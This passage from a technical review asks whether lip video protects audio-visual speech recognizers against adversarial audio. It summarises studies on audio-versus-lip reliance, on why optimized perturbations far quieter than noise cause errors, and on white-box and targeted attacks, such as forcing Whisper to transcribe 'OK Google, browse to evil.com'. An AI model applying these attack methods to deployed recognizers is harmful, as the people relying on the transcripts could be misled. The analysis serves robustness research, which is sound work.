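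Recognizers don't always need noise training to benefit from video. Rouditchenko and colleagues also trained a version of Whisper-Flamingo on clean speech only. In babble at 0 dB, video reduced that version's WER from 21.6% to 13.0%, a 40% reduction. For the version trained with noise, the WER fell from 12.4% to 7.2%, a 42% reduction. AV-HuBERT's benefit from video, by contrast, depended heavily on noise training. Whisper-Flamingo apparently learned to use the lips even when the sound was good enough without them, so video may also help against attacks that don't resemble any training noise.

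### Measuring the audio share

In March 2026, Cappellazzo and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how the balance between sound and lip video changes with noise. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount it adds to the payoff, taken over all the orders in which the players could join.

The audio share can be calculated by treating sound and lips as two players whose payoff is the increase in the log-probability of the word the recognizer writes. Suppose sound alone raises it by 7, lips alone by 3, and both together by 7.5. Sound adds 7 if it joins first and 4.5 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 5.75. Lips add 3 or 0.5, so their value is 1.75. The audio share is 5.75 / 7.5, or 77%. If noise cuts the contribution of sound alone to 2, while lips alone still contribute 3 and both together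 contribute 5, then sound adds 2 and lips add 3 in either order, and the audio share falls to 40%.

Cappellazzo and colleagues treated each short stretch of sound or video as a player. With N players, the value of player i for one piece of the transcript is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of the other players, |C| is the number of players in the set, and f(C) is the log-probability when the recognizer receives only those features. The features left out are set to zero. The audio share then compares the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs:

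audio share = Σ |φᵢ| over sound features / Σ |φᵢ| over all features

A four-second clip gives Llama-AVSR 50 sound features and 50 lip features, which can be combined into more than 10³⁰ sets. Cappellazzo and colleagues therefore estimated the values from 2,000 samples. Two sampling methods gave similar results.

Six recognizers were tested on LRS3: AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo, and three based on language models (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR). For all but Auto-AVSR, the audio share fell from 63–73% in clean speech to 38–46% in babble at −10 dB. AV-HuBERT's share fell gradually over the whole range. Whisper-Flamingo's barely changed until the noise was loud, then dropped from 66% at 0 dB to 40% at −10 dB. Auto-AVSR's share stayed near 57% throughout.

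Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute Auto-AVSR's flat share to its fixed weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper-Flamingo's gates are also fixed and its share moved by more than 30 points. The more relevant difference may be that Whisper-Flamingo's decoder receives audio and video separately, while Auto-AVSR's receives only a blend of the two.

They also tested four of the recognizers on LRS2. The table gives the audio share in babble.

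| SNR of the babble | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR | Whisper-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.4% | 59.9% | 56.5% | 94.7% |
| 10 dB | 64.5% | 59.9% | 56.4% | 94.5% |
| 5 dB | 63.3% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 94.2% |
| 0 dB | 62.2% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 93.1% |
| −5 dB | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.9% | 90.2% |
| −10 dB | 46.0% | 42.7% | 55.3% | 88.3% |

Whisper-Flamingo is the exception here, with an audio share of 88% to 95%. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest the cause is a lip-reading network tuned to TED talks, which Rouditchenko and colleagues also gave as the reason for the model's small gain on LRS2. Video helped the model less where its audio share was higher. At 0 dB, video removed 49% of the errors on LRS3, where the audio share was 66%, but only 17% on LRS2, where the share was 93%.

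For the two recognizers that adapt on LRS2, most of the change comes below 0 dB, when the babble is louder than the speech. At 10 dB, all four shares are within a point of their values in clean speech.

### Does the balance follow noise or errors?

Loud noise causes errors, so a recognizer's audio share could fall in response to either the noise or the errors. To separate the two, Cappellazzo and colleagues grouped clips at the same SNR by their WER, testing Omni-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo at 2.5 and −10 dB. Across the groups, Omni-AVSR's audio share was 60% to 65% at 2.5 dB and 45% to 46% at −10 dB. Whisper-Flamingo's was 67% to 70% at 2.5 dB and 38% to 45% at −10 dB. The share did not consistently rise or fall with WER, so both models weighed audio against video about the same way in clips with many errors as in clips with few.

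At the same SNR, music and environmental sounds moved the balance less than babble did. They also caused far fewer errors. At −10 dB, WERs were 2.6% to 7.8% in music and environmental sounds and 26.3% to 40.9% in babble. So the recognizers respond to how much the noise interferes with speech, not just its loudness, although the balance doesn't track the errors in individual clips.

The balance also changes as the recognizer produces the transcript. On the 20 longest clips, about six seconds each, Whisper-Flamingo's audio share in clean speech rose from 65% at the start to 71% at the end, and Omni-AVSR's rose from 63% to 72%. In loud noise, both shares fell towards the middle and then rose. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the text already produced helps the recognizer interpret the noisy sound. In an attack, that text may already be wrong, which could lead the recognizer to misinterpret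 the rest of the sound. AV-HuBERT's share varied by less than three percentage points.

### What the audio share leaves out

When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed the video from clean clips, the WER of all six recognizers stayed close to its normal level, so an audio share of 65% doesn't mean that 35% of the words depend on the lips. The video made words that were already likely a little more likely, which counts towards its share but rarely changes the transcript.

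A recognizer can benefit from lip video in noise without giving it more weight than usual. In pink noise at −7.5 dB, *Auto-AVSR* reports that video reduced the WER from 56.8% to 16.2%, although the model was not trained on such noise. Noisy sound may not strongly support any word, so a constant contribution from the lips is enough to decide between the candidates. The same contribution would help less against a perturbation that makes the sound strongly support a wrong word.

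Lin and Harte also tested whether recognizers make fewer errors on words that people can more easily recognize from the face, which would suggest that the recognizers use the lips. AVEC made slightly fewer errors on these words in noise at −5 and 0 dB (correlations of about −0.15). Auto-AVSR showed no significant relationship when it had sound, although its visual-only version showed one. The correlations are weak, but the results support the view that Auto-AVSR relies on sound even in noise.

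The audio share ignores the sign of the values, so a researcher studying attacks can't tell from it whether the lip video made the attacker's wrong word more or less likely. Suppose the sound raises the log-probability of that word by 7 and the lip video lowers it by 2. The audio share is 7 / 9, or 78%, the same as if the lip video had raised the log-probability by 2.

Setting features to zero is also a crude way of removing them, because a recognizer may never have received such input in training. When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed all the sound, the four recognizers trained only on sound and video together almost completely failed. AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, whose training included lip reading, did better. Auto-AVSR was among the four that failed, even though a version trained separately for lip reading has a WER of only 19.1% on the same collection. Perhaps the zeros were too unfamiliar,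 or perhaps the audio-visual version never learned to read lips without sound. If the second explanation is right, visual-only WERs overstate how well such a recognizer could do with video alone.

### Why recognizers lean towards sound

Even in babble at −10 dB, audio accounts for about 40% or more of the measured contribution. One reason is that speech is easier to learn from sound, which carries nearly all the distinctions between words, at a much finer time scale than video. Early in training, the network therefore learns to get most words right from sound alone. The remaining errors are small, and because training changes the network in proportion to its errors, the lip-reading part improves slowly.

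A common training technique can strengthen this preference. Engineers often blank some video frames during training so that the recognizer can cope when a camera drops frames or a hand covers the speaker's mouth. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of a Mandarin recognizer with between 0% and 70% of the video frames blanked. The recordings were noisy, and people talked over each other in more than 40% of the speech.

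The versions trained with more missing video frames made fewer errors when most of the video was missing, but more when it was complete. They also became more like an audio-only recognizer. Their error rates changed less as frames disappeared, and their transcripts and internal features were more similar to that recognizer's. Dai and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to depend on features found only in the sound, at the expense of features from the lips and features the two streams share.

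The experiment shows that preparing a recognizer for bad video can make it less able to use good video, which it would need if the sound were under attack. This doesn't explain all of the preference for sound, because Dai and colleagues regard audio-visual recognition as dominated by sound to begin with. Removing sound during training makes a recognizer better able to use video, as it did for the multilingual version of Whisper-Flamingo, and might help extend the benefit of lip video to adversarial audio.

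### Changing the lips while keeping the sound

Shapley values describe what contributes to an output under artificial masking. Changing only the lip video is a more direct test of whether the lips matter. *Read My Lips* reports such a test on a system that generates repaired speech from damaged sound and video. A recognizer then transcribes the repaired speech, so the WER measures how well the system recovered the words.

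In one condition, the video showed the speaker's mouth frozen in its first position. In another, it showed the same speaker saying something else. The sound and all the settings stayed the same. The table gives the WER for the generator without a transcript to guide it.

| Babble | Correct lips | Frozen mouth | Mismatched lips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four words, −10 dB | 26.2% | 41.2% | 48.6% |
| Whole clip, −10 dB | 81.7% | 106.1% | 115.7% |
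| Four words, −20 dB | 39.1% | 43.5% | 49.0% |
| Whole clip, −20 dB | 116.0% | 113.7% | 117.1% |

At −10 dB, showing a frozen mouth or mismatched lips caused many more errors. Mismatched lips caused more errors than a frozen mouth, so the generator was using the video for more than detecting when someone was speaking. When babble at −20 dB covered the whole clip, the generator failed regardless of what the lips showed.

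In the full system, a separate lip reader also gives the generator a transcript. With that transcript held constant, freezing the mouth in the video raised the WER by 45 points when babble at −20 dB covered the whole clip, but by only 9.6 points when the babble covered four words. The difference is partly because noise over a whole clip can affect more words. Still, the lip video clearly had a large causal effect when the noise was severe.

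This is good evidence that a network can depend heavily on lip movements when the sound is bad, but the network was a generator, not a recognizer. The test also didn't include clean audio, so it can't show how much less the network relies on lip movements when the sound seems fine.

### What to expect from a quiet perturbation

Babble at 10 dB SNR barely changes the audio share from its level in clean speech, and a perturbation at 30 dB has only a hundredth of that babble's power. If the balance depends on how noisy the sound is, and not on whether the transcript is correct, the recognizer should rely on the perturbed sound as much as it does on clean speech, even if every word it transcribes is wrong. The second premise would then fail when the recognizer most needed the lip video.

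That is an inference, since none of these studies measured the balance between sound and lip video on adversarial audio. In the study by Cappellazzo and colleagues, the clips with many errors were hard to recognize in ordinary babble, but nobody had optimized their sound to support other words. Recognizers also respond to features rather than to SNR, and a perturbation can change features much more than its loudness would suggest. It might make them resemble noisy speech, which would increase the influence of the lips, or unusually clear speech, which would reduce it. An attacker with white-box access would favour whichever change caused more errors, and attacks could also target attention directly.

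Recognizers rely on sound when speech is clean, but lip video can still change their output. In *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, Portillo López (2026) gave AV-HuBERT 25 clips that paired clean audio of "ba" with video of lips saying "ga". The model output "ba" for 8 clips and the in-between syllable "da" for the other 17. When the lips matched the sound, it output "ba" for 24 of 25. The test was small and used Spanish speakers with a model trained on English, so the proportions may not generalize. But if the result holds for whole sentences, lip video can change how a recognizer transcribes clear sound without making the transcript correct, since AV-HuBERT never output "ga", the syllable on the speaker's lips.

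The inference could be tested by measuring the audio share on the same clips before and after an attack, and again with ordinary noise at the same SNR and with louder noise that causes the same WER. If the share under attack matched the share under the quieter noise, the recognizer would have adjusted no more for the attack than for ordinary noise at that level. A match with the louder noise would mean that the second premise holds after all, and any remaining errors would have to come from speech details the lips don't show or from audio that still outweighs the video.

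## Why an optimized perturbation differs from noise of the same loudness

The third premise is that adversarial audio acts on a recognizer as noise does. If so, the gains from lip video in babble and hiss would be a fair guide to the gains under attack. But a test in noise measures average-case error, the share of random noises at a given loudness that cause a mistake. An attack tests worst-case error, which depends on whether any sound within the budget causes a mistake:

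average-case error = probability that f(x + n, v) ≠ y, for random noise n

worst-case error = 1 if f(x + δ, v) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

A recognizer can have an average-case error close to zero and a worst-case error of 1, and this gap arises easily with sound because a recording contains so many samples. Suppose a recognizer decides between "pet" and "bet" by multiplying each of 16,000 samples (one second of sound at the usual rate) by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results. Noise that moves every sample one unit up or down at random mostly cancels out, so it shifts the total by about √16,000, or 126. An attacker who knows the weights can move each sample one unit in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong word, which shifts the total by 16,000. The attack has the same power as the noise but 126 times the effect. The attacker could also match the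 typical effect of the noise with a signal 42 dB quieter.

### From an error rate to a distance

The same reasoning gives a formula that links errors in noise to adversarial perturbations. Treat a recording as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each sample (d = 16,000 for one second), and keep the lip video fixed. Suppose a flat boundary separates the sounds that the recognizer transcribes correctly from those it gets wrong, and let D be the distance from the clean recording to that boundary. The smallest perturbation that causes an error is perpendicular to the boundary and has length D.

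White Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per sample spreads its power evenly over all directions. Only the part of it that points at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. An error occurs when that part exceeds D, so the error rate μ is

μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below a half, so D is positive. The length of the noise is the square root of the sum of its d squared samples, which is about σ√d. This length grows with the number of dimensions, but D does not.

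*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this formula to small images made of 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54 in these images. If that noise causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, less than a twentieth of the noise's length.

For example, in one second of speech mixed with noise at 0 dB SNR, the speech and the noise both have length σ√16,000, or about 126σ. The error rates in this example are invented.

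| | Audio-only | Audio-visual |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in noise at 0 dB | 20% | 5% |
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.84σ | 1.64σ |
| Amplitude of the smallest successful perturbation, relative to the speech | 1/150 | 1/77 |
| SNR of that perturbation | 43.5 dB | 37.7 dB |

In this model, lip video forces the attacker to nearly double the perturbation's amplitude, a gain of about 6 dB. The gain against ordinary noise is exactly the same, since the noise must grow by that same factor to bring the audio-visual recognizer back to a 20% error rate.

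Lip video is still a weak defence against adversarial audio. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 37.7 dB, the perturbation has about 1/5,900 of the power of the speech, and any louder perturbation can defeat both recognizers. Lip video removes three quarters of the errors caused by noise at 0 dB, but none of those caused by an optimized perturbation at 30 dB.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats recognition as a single decision about a single recording, but published error rates average over many recordings. A rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of them always fail and the rest never do, in which case the formula would greatly understate the distance to an error for the rest. The formula also gives the distance to the first error, not to a ruined transcript. An attacker who wants an error in every second of a longer recording needs roughly one such perturbation per second, which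 leaves the SNR unchanged.

The noise in the model is white, whereas babble concentrates its power at the frequencies of speech. Suppose noise of the same total power fills only a quarter of the dimensions, including the direction towards the boundary. Then √4,000 replaces √16,000, and the two SNRs in the example fall by 6 dB, to 37.5 and 31.7 dB. An attacker can also use other frequencies, so an even quieter perturbation might work.

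The assumption that the boundary is flat matters more. If the correctly transcribed sounds filled a ball around the clean recording, with a radius slightly larger than the length of the noise, the nearest error would be about as far away as the noise, and adversarial audio would have to be as loud as noise. If the boundary had narrow spikes pointing towards the recording, errors could be much closer than the formula predicts, and random noise would almost never land on them.

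Finally, the model assumes that the recognizer uses the video the same way at every SNR. The measurements of audio share suggest that a real recognizer relies on the lips more at 0 dB than at 40 dB. If so, its nearest error might be almost as close as the audio-only recognizer's, and most of the 6 dB would disappear.

### One cause, two very different distances

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". They tested the formula on image classifiers, which have curved boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images, the adversarial example they found was about as far away as the formula predicts given that noise level.

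The predicted and observed distances agree only in rough scale. For one image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For another, the formula predicted 0.246, and a targeted search found an error at 0.189. An untargeted search on the same image found a different wrong label at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an input cause errors, and μ is below a half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the median distance to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat.

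In the speech example, the theorem implies that if lip video leaves a 5% error rate in white noise at 0 dB, an extra perturbation about 38 dB below the speech is enough to cause an error in at least half of the noisy recordings. A method of fusing sound and video can raise this limit only by making fewer errors in noise. To raise it to 30 dB below the speech, the recognizer could fail on only about 3 in 100,000 random noises. For 20 dB below, the rate would have to be less than one in 10³⁶. The theorem doesn't cover clean recordings, which may be safer, and it proves that a perturbation exists but not that an attacker can find it.

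*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest adversarial perturbation that changes a classifier's output with the amount of random noise needed to do the same. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, the noise must be about √d times as large, where d is the number of input dimensions. For the large photographs in the paper's tests, √d was about 400. A classifier can therefore cope well with noise even when a much smaller adversarial perturbation would cause an error.

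The paper also considers an attacker who can change only m randomly chosen dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation grows by a factof √(d/m), so with 1% of the dimensions it is only 10 times as large, or 20 dB louder. In the audio-only example, this attacker would succeed at 23.5 dB instead of 43.5 dB, with the perturbation still far below the level of the noise.

The theorem behind this requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least about 5d/m times the distance to the nearest error, or 500 times for an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the curvature directly, but on four image networks, with m between 1% and 25% of d, the perturbations they found were on average within 10% of the predicted size.

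Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, place these two papers on opposite sides of a debate over whether robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are independent. But the mathematics in both papers shows that moving the boundary farther away reduces both kinds of error, and that the distance to the nearest error remains a small fraction of the length of the noise. The remaining dispute is whether the methods that make a model robust to noise move the boundary.

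Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attacks, and that training on adversarial examples improved accuracy in noise. But one network for handwritten digits had become robust to small perturbations without getting any better in noise. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on images with very low contrast from 85% to 55%, so robustness to one kind of corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

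### Whisper in white noise and under attack

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared white noise with untargeted attacks on speech recognizers. They ran white-box attacks on every size of Whisper, which is known for coping well with noise, using 75 audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives WERs, with parameter counts in millions.

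| Recognizer | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny (39) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base (74) | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small (244) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium (769) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large (1,550) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

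For every size of Whisper, a perturbation at 40 dB did at least as much damage as white noise at 0 dB, which has 10,000 times the power. The linear model predicts roughly this difference in power. The larger versions also did better in both tests, as one would expect if the two kinds of error had the same cause.

The comparison with SpeechBrain, however, suggests that robustness to noise does not always carry over to attacks. Whisper small is similar to SpeechBrain in size and in accuracy on clean speech, but had a much lower error rate in white noise (52.0% against 89.1%). Under attack at 35 dB, their error rates were nearly equal (75.4% and 75.9%). Olivier and Raj conclude that training on huge amounts of varied speech made Whisper robust to noise but not to untargeted attacks. This conclusion depends on a single baseline, but if noise robustness always carried over, some of the large gap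 seen in white noise should have remained under attack.

Whisper resisted targeted attacks slightly better than SpeechBrain did. Olivier and Raj tried to make each recognizer transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com." They succeeded every time with SpeechBrain and for 53% to 82% of recordings with the multilingual versions of Whisper in the table. With only 17 recordings, each success changes the rate by about six percentage points.

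An attacker can also target the weakest step in a system, which random noise can't do. Multilingual Whisper identifies the language before it transcribes. Quiet perturbations aimed at that step, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, raised Whisper medium's WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were poorly represented in its training data. Audio-visual recognizers built on Whisper, such as Whisper-Flamingo, may inherit such weaknesses.

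### A wider comparison of recognizers

In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many more recognizers in 114 scenarios that included noise, echoes, accents and sound effects. They added noise at 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, and ran untargeted attacks at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. They measured the added WER, which is the WER in the test minus the WER on clean speech.

The table shows five of the recognizers. The attack columns give added WER in percentage points. The column for ordinary corruption is on a different scale because it gives less weight to errors when the sound quality is poor.

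| Recognizer | Ordinary corruption | Attack, average | Attack, LibriSpeech | Attack, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 33.5 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| HuBERT XL | 33.5 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 |

On average, Whisper large is the best of the five with ordinary corruption and the second worst under attack, while wav2vec 2.0 large goes from worst to best. This reversal comes entirely from the TED talks. On LibriSpeech, Whisper large is far ahead of wav2vec 2.0 large in ordinary conditions, but the two are level under attack. Shah and colleagues note the difference between the collections but do not explain it. It is safer to conclude that robustness to ordinary corruption is a poor predictor of robustness under attack than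 that one comes at the expense of the other.

Architecture may account for some of the difference. Recognizers that score each moment of the sound without a separate decoder, such as wav2vec 2.0, did better under attack as a group than those with a decoder that generates the transcript piece by piece, such as Whisper. In that kind of decoder, which most audio-visual recognizers also have, one wrong word can lead to others. The two groups also differ in their training data, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of architecture.

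In the benchmark, attacks were also more effective when tailored to each recording. A single perturbation computed in advance and added to every recording raised the WER by 3 to 17 points across the nine main English recognizers. Perturbations optimized for each recording raised it by 31 to 89 points.

### Whether training on noise helps against attacks

Finished recognizers differ in many ways besides noise training, so Pizzi and colleagues kept the architecture the same and changed the training. They trained each of four kinds of recognizer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech in three ways: with unaltered audio, with changes of speed, and with changes of speed plus background noise and echoes. They then ran 300 targeted white-box attacks on each of the twelve resulting models.

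The table compares training without alterations with training that added speed changes, noise and echoes. The third column shows how much louder the perturbation was for the noise-trained version, measured by segmental SNR, the average SNR over short stretches of the recording. The last column comes from applying the linear formula to the two WERs in noise, a comparison Pizzi and colleagues did not make.

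| Architecture | WER in noise | Attack success | Louder perturbation, measured | Louder perturbation, linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 0.3 dB | 0.1 dB |
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 2.7 dB | 2.9 dB |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 3.4 dB | 2.4 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 1.3 dB | 0.4 dB |

Training on noise made little difference to the attack except where it made a recognizer much better in noise, and there the attacker needed a perturbation about 3 dB louder. The rough match with the formula supports the view of Ford and colleagues, but some of it may be luck, because the noise wasn't white, the attacks were targeted, and a WER is not the error rate of a single decision.

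Training wav2vec with speed changes alone doesn't fit this pattern. It barely affected the model's WER in noise, but the attacker then needed a perturbation 4.5 dB louder. Something other than noise robustness must have moved the boundary in this case.

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise training improves adversarial robustness, but their figures support a small improvement for only two of the four architectures. Even the most resistant recognizer output the attacker's exact sentence in 74% of attempts. Auto-AVSR gains about 3 dB from lip video in pink noise, and making a perturbation 3 dB louder means raising its amplitude by only about 40%.

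### Attacks on systems that remove noise

Speech denoisers test the third premise more directly because they are trained to remove added sound. If a perturbation acted like quiet noise, a denoiser should remove it.

*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that made all four open-source denoisers tested output unintelligible sound, although one was much harder to attack. The attacks worked even when the recording was almost clean, with background noise 70 dB below the speech.

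Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers listened to samples from the three more vulnerable denoisers. They could understand the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising, but almost nothing afterwards. When they had to tell the attacked recordings from the originals, they were right 59% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

These attacks had limits. The fourth denoiser had some protection because its gradients grew so large that the search for a perturbation became unstable. A different method of attack might overcome this. Perturbations made for one denoiser transferred poorly to others, and a single inaudible perturbation used on many recordings did little harm. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried to make a denoiser output a chosen sentence, but judged by listening that these attempts mostly failed.

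Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, had more success with attacker-chosen sentences, but used louder perturbations. They attacked a denoiser that directly predicts clean speech. At SNRs of roughly 6 to 13 dB, Whisper's transcripts of the denoiser's output had a word error rate of about 20% against the attacker's sentence. At 32 dB the error rate was above 100%, so the attack failed.

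A diffusion denoiser, which builds its output in many small steps with fresh random noise at each one, resisted better. Even at about 7 dB, the error relative to the attacker's sentence was above 70%. The randomness makes it harder for an attacker to predict how the system will respond to a perturbation. The loud perturbations in these attacks also show that the 40 dB advantage over random noise applies to causing some error, and that imposing a whole sentence can take much more power.

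### Attacks on live speech

An attacker who interferes with live speech can't optimize against the complete recording, because the speaker hasn't finished talking. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, studied this situation using a system that generates a perturbation for the next three seconds from the speech so far and a language model's prediction of what will come next. A wav2vec 2.0 recognizer had a WER of about 2%, which white noise at 20 dB SNR changed by no more than 0.2 points. The generated perturbation raised the WER to as much as 35.6% at the same SNR.

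The attack was usually weaker when the attacker had less information. When the generator had one second of speech to work from, starting the perturbation half a second later reduced the WER from 35.6% to 16.3%. Without the transcript and the predicted words, the same generator raised the WER to at most 19.9% in any condition. A perturbation prepared in advance and used unchanged on every recording raised it to at most 18.5%, still about nine times the WER in white noise.

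Xie and colleagues also ran a conventional attack with access to the whole recording, which reached only 17.0%. An attacker with complete information should do at least as well as one with partial information, so this search was probably far from the worst case. Olivier and Raj caused more damage to all their recognizers with perturbations 20 dB quieter, although they could alter the whole recording rather than just three seconds. A low WER under one attack may therefore only mean that the search was weak. Measuring the average error in random noise requires no search and is much easier to do reliably.

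## Whether correct lip video can outvote wrong sound

The fourth premise is that lip information is enough to correct the errors adversarial audio causes. That depends on how strongly the lips support the right word and how strongly the sound supports a wrong one. Babble mostly leaves a recognizer with low confidence in any word, while an attacker can give it high confidence in the wrong one.

### Adding up the evidence from two streams

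Older audio-visual recognizers combined the streams in a way simple enough to work through by hand. Gurban and Thiran, in *Using Entropy as a Stream Reliability Estimate for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, describe the usual design. It models each word as a chain of states and scores, 100 times a second, how well the sound and the lips fit each state. It then takes the logarithms of the two scores and adds them, after multiplying each by a weight. For whole words, the rule is

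score(w) = λ log p_A(w) + (1 − λ) log p_V(w)

where p_A(w) is the probability of word w given the sound, p_V(w) is its probability given the lips, and λ is the weight of the sound, between 0 and 1. The word with the highest score wins. This is log-linear fusion. Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa (2020), in *Multimodal Integration for Large-Vocabulary Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, used the same rule with neural networks supplying the probabilities and another small network setting the weights at each moment.

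Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If the two streams err independently and the candidate words are equally common, the correct rule in probability theory is to multiply the streams' probabilities, each with a weight of 1. Using λ = 0.5 halves both weights, which makes the result less certain but doesn't change which word ranks first.

Suppose a speaker says "vet" and the only other candidate is "bet". The upper teeth touch the lower lip for /v/, while the lips close for /b/, so the lip video favors "vet" by 70 to 30. In loud babble, the sound is almost useless and favors "bet" by 55 to 45. If the recognizer gives both streams full weight, "vet" scores 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315 and "bet" scores 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165. The recognizer therefore picks "vet", with a probability of 0.315 / 0.480, or about 66%.

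Now suppose a perturbation makes the sound favor "bet" by 99 to 1. "Vet" gets 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 and "bet" gets 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297. The probability of the right word drops to about 2%, although the lip evidence hasn't changed.

| | Babble | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lips, "vet" to "bet" | 70 to 30 | 70 to 30 |
| Sound, "vet" to "bet" | 45 to 55 | 1 to 99 |
| Probability of "vet", both counted in full | 66% | 2% |
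| "Vet" wins if λ is below | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The last row comes from setting the two scores equal. In babble, almost any reasonable weighting gives the right word. Under attack, the scores are equal at λ = log(70/30) / [log(70/30) + log(99)], or 0.16, so the recognizer gets the word right only if the weight on sound is below about 0.16. But in a digit recognizer that Gurban and Thiran tested, the best weight on sound was 0.9 when the sound was clean, and a quiet perturbation leaves it nearly clean.

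Experiments in noise agree with the first column. At −10 dB in white noise, Gurban and Thiran got 38% of digits right from sound, 55% from lips and 67% from both. The lip readers that Yu and colleagues used in 2020 had WERs above 83%. Even so, the best possible weights, which they calculated using the correct transcripts, reduced the average WER from 39.8% with sound alone to 23.2%. Their trained network, which set the weights without the transcripts, reached 29.9%. Weak lip evidence can therefore help a lot when the sound is merely uninformative.

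The logarithm also amplifies confident errors, because it falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. Either stream can therefore effectively rule out a word, even the correct one. Averaging the probabilities themselves would limit this effect, and the recognizer would still choose "vet" under the attack for any λ below 0.29. Gurban and Thiran cite a comparison in which multiplication worked better than averaging, but it combined several kinds of audio features, not sound and lip video.

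### Judging reliability by confidence

A recognizer could protect itself by lowering λ whenever the sound is unreliable. Heckmann, Berthommier and Kroschel (2002), in *Noise Adaptive Stream Weighting in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, compared several ways to estimate the reliability of the sound and converted the estimate into a fusion weight. Gurban and Thiran used entropy, which measures how evenly a stream spreads its probability over the candidates:

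H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

They assumed that a stream is probably right when it strongly favors one candidate. In one version of their method, each stream gets a raw weight of (H_max − H) / H_max, where H is the entropy of the stream's probabilities across the candidates and H_max is the entropy of a perfectly even spread. They then scale the weights to add up to one.

In the babble example, the sound has an entropy of 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, and the lips have 0.88. The weight on the sound, λ, is therefore 0.06, so the recognizer almost ignores the babble, as it should. Under attack, the entropy of the sound falls to 0.08 bits and λ rises to 0.89, but the recognizer chooses the right word only if λ is less than a sixth.

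With only two candidates, this method always picks the same winner as equal weighting, because under both methods the more confident stream wins any disagreement. With more candidates, the winner can differ, but the method still rests on the assumption that confidence means reliability.

Other signs of reliability have a similar weakness. The measures that Yu and colleagues used in 2020 include entropy, how far the best candidates stand out from the others, the estimated SNR, and the brightness and sharpness of the video. Some compare the streams' confidence, but none measures whether the streams support the same words. *Fusing information streams in end-to-end audio-visual speech recognition* (2021) describes a newer type of recognizer that receives the estimated SNR, the pitch of the voice and the confidence of a face detector. A quiet perturbation that produces a convincing "bet" could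 appear reliable on all these measures.

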